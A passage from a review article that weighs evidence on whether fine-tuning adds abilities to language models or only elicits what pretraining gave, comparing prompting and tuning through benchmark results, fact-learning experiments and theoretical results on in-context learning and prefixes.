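Their other results suggest a more limited interpretation. An example of English-to-Czech translation produced the same high similarity when the model then judged the sentiment of a review. The effect that prompting and tuning shared in that case was probably more general than a lesson about sentiment, perhaps something like a readiness to give an answer at that point. Llama-2 13B was already close to both states without an example, apparently because the instruction alone was enough.

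The final hidden state determines the next word, so two models that are about to output "Positive" will tend to have similar final states regardless of how they arrived at it. In the middle layers, where more of the processing happens, the similarity between prompting and tuning was low. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two methods can produce the same output, but gives little reason to think they use the same computation.

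Zhao and colleagues found a clear difference between the methods over longer answers. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities p and q of two models,

D = Σ_w p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)),

which is zero when the two agree completely. With the URIAL prompt, Mistral-7B-v0.2 differed from the same model without a prompt for only the first few tokens of an answer. After that the divergence fell almost to zero, as it should if the beginning of an answer is enough to tell a base model what kind of text it is writing. Tuning on just three examples caused a larger and more lasting divergence, and tuning on 4,000 caused a larger one still.

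That last result arises partly because the researchers measured the divergence on 25 SkillMix answers that the model tuned on all 4,000 examples had already seen in training. A different probability distribution also doesn't imply a new ability. But it does mean that tuning does more than make the effect of the URIAL prompt permanent, even where the two lead to similar scores.

### Mathematics, code and facts

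A good conversational style can make weak content harder to notice. When Hewitt and colleagues asked how US states got their names, one of the models tuned on a single task gave a fluent, well-organised answer that wrongly said Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent. A judge who compares overall quality may give such an answer some credit despite the error.

MT-Bench's separate categories make it possible to look beyond the overall impression. These scores cover both turns, with URIAL first and the official tuned model second:

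| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Humanities | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 3.35 / 3.40 | 3.80 / 5.45 | 8.95 / 9.90 | 7.98 / 9.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 / 6.50 | 4.35 / 6.40 | 9.00 / 9.80 | 7.60 / 9.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.80 / 7.35 | 4.35 / 7.85 | 8.00 / 10.00 | 8.10 / 9.80 |
| GPT-4 | 5.98 / 6.80 | 5.55 / 8.55 | 5.93 / 9.95 | 6.10 / 9.65 |

The two Llama base models fell furthest behind in mathematics and coding, which might suggest that Meta's post-training added skill in those subjects. But GPT-4's base model was much further behind in humanities and writing than in mathematics. Each category has only ten questions, so a few failed follow-ups can move a score considerably. The repetition penalty that Zhao and colleagues applied to base models may also have lowered the mathematics and coding scores, because correct code and calculations have to repeat variable names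 and digits.

A base model may also score well below its ability in mathematics when given a conversational prompt. An and colleagues tested models on GSM8K with eight worked solutions in the prompt. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.7% of the problems. It solved 51.0% after instruction tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of 52,000 requests and responses, and 43.6% after response tuning on the same collection. Accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 63.4% to 59.8% after instruction tuning and 56.9% after response tuning. A model can therefore become a much better assistant while getting worse at mathematics and exam questions.

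Those losses are weak evidence about tuning data chosen to teach a subject. Alpaca is a broad mixture, and LIMA and SkillMix were also designed to produce good general answers, so a base model could do well on the corresponding tests by using what it already had. Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on 1,000 worked mathematics problems, but they judged the models on general requests and did not report whether their mathematics had improved. None of these experiments tested models on new facts introduced in the tuning data. A few examples can bring out much of a base model's ability to hold a conversation, but to find out whether tuning can add reasoning skill or knowledge, researchers have to train models on data that teaches it and count correct answers.

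## Gains that grow with the amount of fine-tuning data

Models need very little tuning data to hold a conversation, but for tasks such as totaling a bill, users care more about a correct answer than a pleasant reply. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore tuned base models on one kind of task at a time, with increasing numbers of examples, and counted correct answers. They interpreted the superficial alignment hypothesis to mean that a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining and that a small number of examples can bring it to its best score on a task. Zhou and colleagues had written that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

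### Accuracy and the number of examples

The team used base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The training sets contained up to 7,500 school math problems from GSM8K, 10,000 programming exercises and 2,700 questions about linked facts, many of them multihop, meaning they take more than one step to answer. One multihop question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, so the model must first identify her as Shirley Temple. For instruction following, the team used two training collections, Conifer and Dolly, and tested the models on IFEval, a set of requests with explicit constraints. Conifer's requests contain similar constraints, while Dolly's are simpler questions, such as how to start running.

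Scores rose roughly as a power law,

P = a · D^(1/b),

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that the team fitted separately for each model and task. The larger b is, the less each additional example helps. The constants for Llama-3-8B give these scores:

| Task | a | b | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 examples | Relative gain from doubling the data |
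|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 9.5% |
| Multihop questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 9.3% |
| Instructions (Conifer) | 31.06 | 11.90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 6.0% |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 30.94 | 21.12 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 3.3% |
| Coding | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 3.0% |

For mathematics, 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66) is about 48%, close to the 46.5% the model scored. Doubling the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.095, at any point on the curve. Doubling the score would take 2^7.66, or about 200, times as much data. The coding curve is so flat that going from 100 examples to 10,000 would raise the score only from 33% to 40%.

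The power law is a useful summary, but the experiment tests it only weakly. Each curve has two adjustable constants and is fitted to only a handful of dataset sizes. The formula gives a score of zero for the untuned model, and its mathematics score would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples, so it can hold only over a limited range. For multihop questions, the formula gives 28% at 1,000 examples, but the model scored 36%. That test had only 100 questions, so chance could explain much of the difference.

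Larger datasets also meant longer training. The team made three passes through each dataset, which at their listed batch sizes works out to 150 weight updates for 100 examples and about 1,400 for 7,500. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the additional updates rather than from a greater variety of problems.

The upward trend is better supported. The team repeated the mathematics test on GSM1k, a separate set of school problems, in case the base models had seen GSM8K's test questions in pretraining, and found a similar trend. Better base models also scored higher at every amount of data. As the fine-tuning data grows from 100 to 7,500 mathematics problems, the fitted curves rise from 34% to 62% for Llama-3-8B and from 53% to 86% for Llama-3-70B.

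### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama-3 models at four stages: before tuning, and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. They had GPT-4o check each answer for formatting and reasoning errors, and for arithmetic errors in mathematics. One answer could contain several kinds of error.

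Format errors fell sharply after fine-tuning on 100 examples and then barely changed, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. The team reports that the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with the number of reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 for mathematics and 0.99 for multihop questions, where 1 is a perfect linear relation) than with the number of format errors (0.93 and 0.83).

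Those correlations add little to the argument. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem nearly always contains a faulty step, so the counts of wrong answers and faulty steps would rise and fall together whatever tuning did. The format check was also narrow. In mathematics, it tested only whether the response gave an explanation, followed by four hash signs and the final answer. A model might pass it and still be bad at breaking a problem into useful steps. Getting better at this would count as better reasoning, even if the model could already do each step.

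### A thousand examples of style or of mathematics

One experiment compared copies of Llama-3-8B tuned on 1,000 examples each, to separate the effect of learning a general style from that of practicing a task. One copy learned from the LIMA examples, which teach a model to answer like a helpful assistant, and the others learned from examples of the task being tested. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the copy tuned on math problems scored 46.5%. On multihop questions, the LIMA copy scored 21% and the copy tuned on such questions scored 36%.

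GPT-4o then compared the two versions' answers, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA study. On GSM8K, it preferred the LIMA version's answer in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version's in only 0.24%. The mathematics version had learned GSM8K's terse style of short questions and calculations, which probably looked poor beside a full explanation. GPT-4o must have preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16% of the problems, even if every correct answer from the LIMA version won its comparison.

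The judge did better on multihop questions, where it chose the more accurate model 57% of the time and the LIMA version 20%. The judge's preference can be a reasonable guide to accuracy on some tasks but very misleading on others. This is a serious problem for the evidence on conversation, much of which relies on such judges.

### New ability or more reliable use of an old one

Fewer reasoning errors could still come only from a model applying familiar methods more consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues tested both base and tuned models without worked examples, to keep the effect of tuning clear, so their study did not measure how well a base model does mathematics with a good prompt. In the test by An and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version of the same base model, solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems with eight worked solutions in its prompt. That is better than Llama-3-8B did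 after training on 1,000 problems, and only about 7 points below the 62% that the power law gives for training on 7,500.

This comparison is rough because the two base models are not identical, and because Raghavendra and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness and a repetition penalty, which may have caused some calculation errors in their tuned models. But it suggests that a good prompt could have closed most of the gap between the LIMA version's 14.7% and the mathematics version's 46.5%. The case that tuning added a skill is stronger for the weaker models that Snell and colleagues studied, which failed even with worked solutions.

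As with QNLI, there is no comparison with a base model given as many solved problems in its prompt as the tuned model saw in training. Without that control, the power law shows that more data helps, but not why. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reject the assumption that needing many examples means the capability was missing.

### Changing only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* approaches the question from inside the network, at its final matrix W. This matrix converts the last hidden state h into a score for every possible next token:

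scores = W · h.

The team left all the earlier layers of a base model unchanged and trained only an adjustment ΔW to this last matrix, so the scores became (W + ΔW) · h. They chose ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the official tuned version. The modified model can produce different words, but the original layers still compute each hidden state. The team uses the term "superficial knowledge" for whatever tuning can teach in this way.

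The results are in per cent. The harmful-response rate is the share of answers to dangerous requests that received the worst safety grade.

| Model | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: output layer only | GSM8K: official tuned | Harmful: base | Harmful: output layer only | Harmful: official tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
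| Mistral 7B | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 92 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the output layer was nearly enough for safety, and it removed toxic language in all four models. In mathematics, it recovered between a quarter and 62% of the improvement from full tuning. On TruthfulQA, the modified Llama-2 7B scored 66%, close to the tuned model's 68%, but the modified 13B model scored 55%, well below its tuned counterpart's 71%.

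The published answers show how style can improve a model's mathematics. One problem asks for the cost of three dozen doughnuts, two dozen cupcakes and six dozen cheesecakes, with prices per dozen. The base Llama-2 model added up the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it got each subtotal right but added them up wrong, giving $894 instead of $694. Starting its answer with "To find" apparently led it to solve the problem step by step. In another problem, about a runner who does three sprints three times a week, the modified model also worked step by step but left out the second multiplication by three.

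Another experiment gives stronger evidence that part of the mathematical improvement was elicitation. The team used only the 7B pair to train a different adjustment, whose only input was the base model's highest token scores. Applying it to the 13B base model raised GSM8K accuracy from 6.6% to 16.8%, a larger gain than the 7B model had made. A fixed conversion from one set of token scores to another seems unlikely to have taught the larger model arithmetic. More likely, it steered the model towards written-out solutions it could already produce.

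The remaining gap in mathematics is harder to interpret. Few-shot prompting changes the hidden states in every layer, so a prompt may still produce an improvement that the output layer cannot reproduce. The comparison included only one prompt, URIAL, whose examples are conversational. This prompt raised GSM8K accuracy to 4.9% for Llama-2 7B and 17.7% for the 13B model. A prompt with worked mathematics problems would have been a much stronger test.

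The term "superficial" is also debatable, because the adjustment might learn more than style. In Llama-2 7B, the output matrix is large, with about 131 million entries, and the team trained the adjustment partly on questions from GSM8K's training data. The gap to the official Llama-2 versions also includes the effect of their preference training.

Research on the other layers also indicates that tuning does more than change the output. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that tuning changes the final layers most and leaves the middle of the network relatively stable. Yet when they trained only the middle layers, accuracy on GSM8K reached 37.5%, compared with 28% when they applied LoRA to all layers. The largest changes were evidently not the most useful for mathematics. But a change in the middle layers could redirect an existing computation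 as easily as create a new one.

### Teaching a model new facts

Facts allow a cleaner test than mathematics because a base model cannot have learned about an event that happened after its pretraining data ended. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for Llama-3-8B, and wrote a direct question and a multihop question about each. For example, Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. The direct question was which artist had that song, and the multihop question was the name of the artist's father.

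They compared the base model with a version already tuned on older multihop questions, which contained no news from after the cutoff. They then supplied the new facts either by further tuning or in the prompt. For the tuning, they used the direct questions, with the event and the answer as the target response. These are the scores in per cent:

| How the model received the new facts | Base model: direct | Base model: multihop | Multihop-tuned model: direct | Multihop-tuned model: multihop |
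|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Further tuning | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| In the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Tuning clearly added knowledge. After training on the events, the base model answered 37% of the multihop questions, up from 12%, although none of these questions were in its training data. This contradicts the claim that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, but it hardly affects the original claim of "almost entirely", since 100 facts add very little to what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

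The direct questions are less informative because the model had trained on those exact questions. Even so, the base model got 35 of the 100 wrong, which suggests that learning facts this way is unreliable. The form of the training text also mattered. When trained on plain statements of the events, as in pretraining, the base model correctly answered only 35% of the direct questions and 16% of the multihop ones.

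The paper's scores don't clearly support its stronger conclusion that tuning a model for reasoning makes it better at learning new facts. Before either model had seen the events, the multihop-tuned model already led the base model by 27% to 12% on multihop questions. Training on the events raised those scores to 55% and 37%. The gains of 28 and 25 points are practically the same on a test of 100 questions, and the base model gained more on the direct questions.

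When the facts were in the prompt, the multihop-tuned model did benefit more. But the base model's scores there are suspiciously low. It answered only 49% of the direct questions, although the prompt contained every answer. It probably had trouble with the form of the task, since tuning it on LIMA, which teaches general question answering and no news, raised its multihop score from 34% to 48%, more than a third of the way to the multihop-tuned model's 71%. The rest of the gap may come from better reasoning from one fact to another, or from practice with the team's step-by-step format.

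### More examples and worse recall

Fine-tuning on new facts can also damage a model's existing knowledge. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gekhman and colleagues (2024) identified overfitting to tuning data as a major source of hallucinations (fluent but false answers) and found that unfamiliar data makes the problem worse. Raghavendra and colleagues saw something similar with their news events, where many of the wrong multihop answers began with a false account of the event. Tuning for reasoning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

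Ye and colleagues measured the damage with questions about facts from Wikipedia, such as facts about places. They first had each base model complete every fact many times with differently worded prompts, then sorted the facts into five groups by how often the model was right. The model never correctly completed the facts in the lowest group. They then tuned five Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on facts from one group at a time and tested them on other facts from all five groups.

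Whichever group the training facts came from, the models did best after just 240 examples. Beyond that, accuracy tended to fall. When the team tuned Llama-3-8B on facts it had never got right, its average score was about 9 points lower after 1,920 examples than after 240. These are its scores in per cent after 1,920 examples:

| How often the base model knew the training facts | Test facts it never knew | Test facts it knew 25–50% of the time | Test facts it knew over 75% of the time | Average of all five groups |
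|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.8 | 55.0 | 83.5 | 45.5 |
| 25–50% of the time | 0.8 | 75.6 | 90.7 | 57.5 |
| Over 75% of the time | 0.6 | 68.3 | 93.2 | 53.9 |

Training on unknown facts gave the worst results on facts the model already knew at least partly. It also barely improved results on other unknown facts, because learning where one person was born does not reveal where another was. The study therefore measures how tuning affects access to existing knowledge. It does not report how many of the new facts the models learned, and each model saw its training facts only once.

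This may explain why more data helped in mathematics and hurt here. GSM8K problems share methods, so practice on one can help with the next, whereas a fact is usually useful only for questions about that fact. Once a model has learned to give short answers to factual questions, training on more examples does little to improve its test results, and the weight changes can still interfere with its stored knowledge. The claim that a small number of examples is enough therefore holds up well for recalling known facts.

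The team tested the idea of interference by undoing part of the tuning. They ranked the weights by how much each had changed and returned the most altered ones to their original values. For the Llama-3-8B model trained on 1,920 unknown facts, resetting 20% of the weights reversed more than 90% of the total change and raised the average score from 45.0% to 54.8%, almost what the model had scored after only 240 examples. Accuracy on the training data also improved, so many of the changes had not helped the model learn those examples. Resetting 60% of the weights lowered the score to 1.5%, probably because the model no longer gave short answers to questions.

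### Base models on literary and linguistic questions

The largest reported gap between base and tuned models comes from *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 17 models on 236 questions by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Many of the questions contain traps. One quotes a speech from *Othello* and asks how it shows Othello's jealous suspicions of Desdemona, although he has none at that point in the play. Experts compared each response with an ideal answer and scored it 0, 1 or 2.

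Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training appears necessary for expert competence in analysing language. DeepSeek V3's base model earned 2.7% of the available points, and its tuned version earned 40.5%. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 scored 2.5% before tuning and 34.9% after. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 72.3%.

The prompting method does not support such a strong conclusion. Each model received one question at a time, with no worked examples or further explanation, and the base models had shorter limits on answer length than the tuned versions. Plain requests put base models at a disadvantage in other tasks too, and open-ended essay questions are especially unsuited to a model that only continues text. A base model could therefore score near zero and still have considerable hidden ability, like the ability Hewitt and colleagues brought out by training base models on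 answers alone.

Blank answers explain little of the gap. The Ministral base model left 22 questions blank, and each counted as zero. But both base models scored only 2.9% even on the questions that every model answered. They also did badly in a second run with reworded questions, graded by GPT-5.6 Sol, in which they left nothing blank. The researchers acknowledge that differences in prompting and answer length limit how much of the gap they can attribute to training. The experts could also see the name of the model they were grading.

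Other research they cite is more favourable to base models. One study found that base models were already somewhat sensitive to what speakers imply, and that post-training made them more so. Another found that instruction tuning can make models worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both skills are relevant to LALA, but its questions also require the model to explain its judgment in an essay, which is what a base model without examples does worst.

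A fairer test would put several of the experts' questions and ideal answers in the base model's prompt and give it the same length limit as the tuned model. The benchmark is public, so other researchers could run this test. It could also check the paper's claim that post-training adds linguistic skills piecemeal, which is based on the tuned models' uneven scores, with better results on logic than on literary interpretation. In every broad category, at least 96.9% of the base models' marks for individual skills were zero, so their scores could not show which skills they were better or worse at. If base models given examples also did better on logic than on literary interpretation, the unevenness would more likely have come from pretraining.

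## What prompting can and cannot imitate in theory

Researchers can test only the prompts they think of, so a weak few-shot score doesn't rule out a better prompt. A proof can cover every possible prompt, but only under assumptions about the model. Theoretical results seem to conflict. Some suggest that a base model with the right prompt can match any fine-tuned version of itself, while others identify tasks that a model can do only after its weights are changed, whatever the prompt.

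### Putting the tuning data in the prompt

Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, argues that prompting can match fine-tuning. The argument concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. It claims that for any fine-tuned version of a base model and any permitted error ε, some prompt brings the base model's answer probabilities within ε of the tuned model's. Sharma makes three assumptions:

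- The base model has unlimited context length and computation.
- With those resources it is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any calculation that a computer program could.
- Whoever writes the prompt has the fine-tuning data.

Sharma's proof has three steps. Fine-tuning is a finite calculation on a finite dataset, so a program could compute whatever the tuned model computes. A Turing-complete base model can run any program, including that one. Sharma builds a prompt from the tuning examples, puts the new question at the end, and argues that the base model will infer the task from the examples. For typical tasks, the error should shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the number of examples N grows.

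The last step does not follow from the one before it. Turing-completeness would justify a prompt containing a program that simulates the tuned model, but Sharma's prompt contains examples, and the proof does not show that they would make the base model run the right program. Also, a transformer can be Turing-complete with specially chosen weights that pretraining may never find. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that in-context learning works well. Sharma's more detailed theorems denote the error of in-context learning by η and assume that it is small. Researchers test base models with examples to find out how large this error is, so the proof assumes much of its conclusion.

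One of these theorems drops the unlimited context. For outputs of l tokens from a vocabulary of V, it puts the number of examples needed in the prompt at the order of

k = (l log V / ε²) · log(1/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. For 100-token answers, a vocabulary of 50,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with the unspecified constant set to one, this gives

(100 × 10.82 / 0.01) × 2.996 ≈ 324,000 examples.

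The answers alone would take about 32 million tokens. The largest context window Sharma mentions is 1 million tokens, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Filling that window with 10,000 answers, leaving no room for the questions, would guarantee an ε of only about 0.57.

Prompting may need far fewer than hundreds of thousands of examples, because the formula only gives a number that should be enough. On MT-Bench, putting 20 to 30 examples in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt worked as well as tuning it on thousands. But the theorem guarantees little about prompts that fit in a real context window, and the error η remains even with enough examples.

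The derivation is also unsound. Its last step replaces log(V^l/δ), which equals l log V + log(1/δ), with log(1/δ). Restoring the missing term raises the figure from 324,000 to about 117 million. The formula also conflicts with another theorem in the paper. For a single output token, with the same ε and δ, the formula requires about 3,200 examples, while the other theorem requires about 15 million to guarantee the same accuracy in one context. The paper is a single-author preprint and leaves benchmark testing to future work, so the formula is closer to a conjecture than an established bound.

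### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Sharma's claim that a base model will infer the task from examples relies on *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts from the idea that documents are consistent. A biography that begins with a name usually goes on to a nationality and an occupation, so a model that works out what kind of text it is continuing will predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the document's concept. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model makes the same inference and predicts "Polish".

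Under this account the model's answer is an average over concepts c, each weighted by how well it explains the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_c p(answer | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt).

Each example in the prompt shifts the odds between concepts. Suppose the right concept starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against a rival, and each example is three times as probable under the right concept as under the rival. After ten examples, the odds are 3^10 to 1,000, or about 59 to 1 in favour of the right concept. The examples have selected a pattern the model already had, without changing the network's weights or teaching it anything new about nationalities.

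Prompts made of examples differ from ordinary text, since a real biography does not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that a model still infers the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that the evidence in each example outweighs the noise from the unnatural joins between examples. They also trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned in context from this data, and the concept structure was crucial to that ability.

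The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that pretraining included the concept behind the prompt. The second assumption is reasonable for a theory of how prompts select known tasks, but it means Sharma cannot apply the theory to tasks that were absent from pretraining.

### When the weights have to change

An invented example shows what happens outside that assumption. A predictor has been trained on long sequences of flips, each from one of two coins. One coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8, and the predictor has learned to combine them perfectly. If w is its current probability for the 0.8 coin, it predicts heads with probability

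0.8w + 0.2(1 − w).

Every head in the prompt multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four, and every tail divides them by four. Starting from even odds, ten heads in a row raise the odds to about a million to one and the prediction to just under 0.8. No prompt can raise the prediction above 0.8, because w cannot exceed 1.

Now the predictor has to deal with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. The best it can do is to predict 0.8 every time. Its average extra loss per flip, compared with a predictor that knows the coin, is then

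0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. The smallest possible loss on this coin is 0.325 nats, so the predictor does about 11% worse than it should, however many flips it has seen. Tuning its weights on flips of the new coin can move the prediction to 0.9 and remove the extra loss.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) work out a general rule for when prompting can succeed. A network that minimises prediction error over many tasks approaches the ideal Bayesian predictor for that collection of tasks. A long enough prompt can make such a predictor practically optimal on a new target if the target is a single task covered in pretraining. Prompting may fail if the target requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task, as with the 0.9 coin,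 or, more surprisingly, if the target is a mixture of familiar tasks.

The team tested these predictions on small transformers and LSTMs. They pretrained the networks on flips of coins whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads. The team then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin with a 0.2 probability of heads.

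Even the best prompt of six flips did not make the networks optimal on this coin. After one head in six flips, the ideal prediction is 2/8, or 0.25, and one more head would raise it to 0.33. A much longer prompt would keep the prediction near 0.2. The researchers also tried soft prompts, which consist of trained vectors instead of tokens, and one with six vectors made both networks optimal.

In the harder test, each sequence came from a coin with bias 0.2 or one with bias 0.8, with equal probability. An ideal predictor only has to determine which of the two coins produced the sequence, whereas the pretrained network starts by treating every bias as possible. Flips in the prompt can shift and narrow the network's single range of likely biases, but cannot split it into two. Soft prompts improved the networks' predictions without making them optimal, and lengthening the prompts from six vectors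 to 25 did not help. Training all the weights reached the optimum, and so did LoRA on the transformer. Both biases were within the pretraining range, so a prompt can fail even when no individual task is new.

### What a prefix does to attention

The Bayesian account treats the network as a whole. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, look inside it, at attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. At position i, an attention head divides its attention among the available positions in shares A_ij that add up to 1. Its output is

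t_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,

where v_j is a vector computed from the token at position j. Adding one prefix vector gives the head something else to attend to. If the prefix takes a share a_i, the output becomes

(1 − a_i) · t_i + a_i · v_prefix.

The prefix scales down the attention to every other token by the same factor. If a head at the word "sailed" gives 0.6 of its attention to "storm", 0.3 to "ferry" and 0.1 to "port", a prefix that takes half the attention reduces these to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Storm" still gets twice as much as "ferry". Changing the weights can alter or reverse these ratios. The prefix can only pull the output towards a fixed vector, or a combination of several if the prefix is longer.

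Text prompts have the same limitation. In a left-to-right model, later tokens cannot change the vectors computed for earlier ones, so a prompt placed before the input acts on each layer as a prefix would. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this equivalence layer by layer for soft prompts.

Petrov and colleagues illustrate the limitation with a small transformer that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order. Its attention head attended to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning changed it to attend to the largest first, and the model learned to sort in descending order. With a trained prefix, the head kept attending to the zeros, the smallest numbers, and the model produced an unsorted list. Fine-tuning as few weights as a prefix has trainable values can be enough to learn a new task, so the small size of a prefix does not explain such failures.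 The researchers conclude that prefixes can bring out skills from pretraining, and combine them for some similar new tasks, but may not be able to teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

The result applies exactly only to a layer whose inputs stay the same, such as the first. Later layers receive vectors that the prefix has already changed, so their attention can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that trained prefixes significantly change attention patterns in real language models and still perform badly. The paper therefore questions whether fixed attention explains the poor performance, and instead suggests a trade-off in which a prefix that is long relative to the input crowds the input out, while a short one has little influence.

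Snell and colleagues found that rank-1 LoRA improved the weaker models' results on MMLU, while a trained prefix did not. This agrees with the theory but does not confirm it, because they had trouble training longer prefixes.

### The assumption that separates the results

Sharma's theorem doesn't apply to the two-coin predictor, which cannot run arbitrary programs and so is not Turing-complete. The predictor is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, even though fine-tuning on the 0.9 coin makes it predict heads with a probability of 0.9 and no prompt brings the original above 0.8. Sharma assumes that the base model's fixed weights can already support any computation, while Genewein and colleagues ask what those weights can support after a particular course of pretraining.

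The disagreement nearly disappears when the pretraining distribution is broad enough. Genewein and colleagues consider the Solomonoff mixture, an idealised predictor that averages over every process a computer program could generate. They show that a prompt can bring it as close as desired to any computable target. The prompt is a sample from the target, and lengthening it brings the predictor closer, but it may have to be extremely long. Whether a short prompt would do is an open problem.

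Other proofs of the power of prompting also depend on favourable weights. According to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a suitable transformer with a single attention head can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function given the right prefix. In a simpler construction by Petrov and colleagues, one soft token holds a table of answers, and the network's weights are designed to look up the right entry. A network with arbitrary pretrained weights might not perform this lookup. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no trained prompt can make a single-layer transformer with fixed weights learn certain datasets.

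Unlimited context can be a disadvantage. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that if a prompt made of ordinary tokens is long enough relative to the answer, a fixed transformer gives almost the same probability to that answer for every question of the same length that ends in the same token. The question's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to its length divided by the prompt's length. Sharma's argument requires the error to approach zero as examples are added, so it cannot hold for a transformer of this kind if the prompt keeps growing while the questions and answers stay short.

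Yu and colleagues do not show that today's long prompts have this problem, because the prompt length at which it begins depends on the transformer and could be far beyond any real context window. They also prove that some transformers avoid the problem when the prompt's length stays in proportion to the answer's.

### From coins to language models

Language models have a wider repertoire than two coins, because their pretraining text includes worked exercises, computer code and explanations of unfamiliar rules. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what would count as substantially new to a frontier model. They also list reasons why a real model may not behave like the Bayesian ideal, including limited data, limited capacity and imperfect training. Because of these limitations, a real model may fail to use a pattern that was in its pretraining data, or it may generalise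 beyond that data in a way that the ideal predictor would not.

A prompt can select a procedure for learning as well as a finished task. For example, after a prompt with 900 heads in 1,000 flips, the predictor trained on coins of every bias gives heads a probability of 0.899, although its training may not have included a coin with a bias of exactly 0.9. It has learned to estimate a coin's bias, while the two-coin predictor has only learned to choose between two biases. Genewein and colleagues cite research in which transformers fit linear functions to the examples in their prompts, and argue that this is compatible with the Bayesian account if the set of possible tasks includes learning algorithms.

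There is some evidence that in-context learning can go beyond what a model saw in pretraining. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes transformers that behave like Bayesian predictors and also generalise to classes of functions missing from their pretraining. This evidence comes from mathematical functions, which are much simpler than language. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models, but even when a model follows Bayes' rule closely, we may not know which tasks it is averaging over.

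A model can apply a familiar procedure to new facts. When Raghavendra and colleagues put recent news events in Llama-3-8B's prompt, it answered many more questions about them, presumably because it had plenty of practice at finding answers in text during pretraining. The limit on mixtures may also matter less for language models than for coins. A written prompt can state that the next document will be in either French or Spanish, and a model that can use this statement does not have to infer the two possibilities from samples. Genewein and colleagues prove that a prompt can set up a mixture in this way if the predictor treats the prompt as a program describing the target, though they call their construction artificial.

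The theory does not identify which real tasks need tuning, but it suggests that the most likely candidates require a computation unlike anything the model can assemble from its pretraining. A few-shot failure on QNLI is poor evidence that QNLI is such a task, since the same model can already find answers in passages. Tuning also does not always give better results than prompting. Genewein and colleagues cite comparisons in which models generalised more flexibly from examples in the prompt than from tuning on them.

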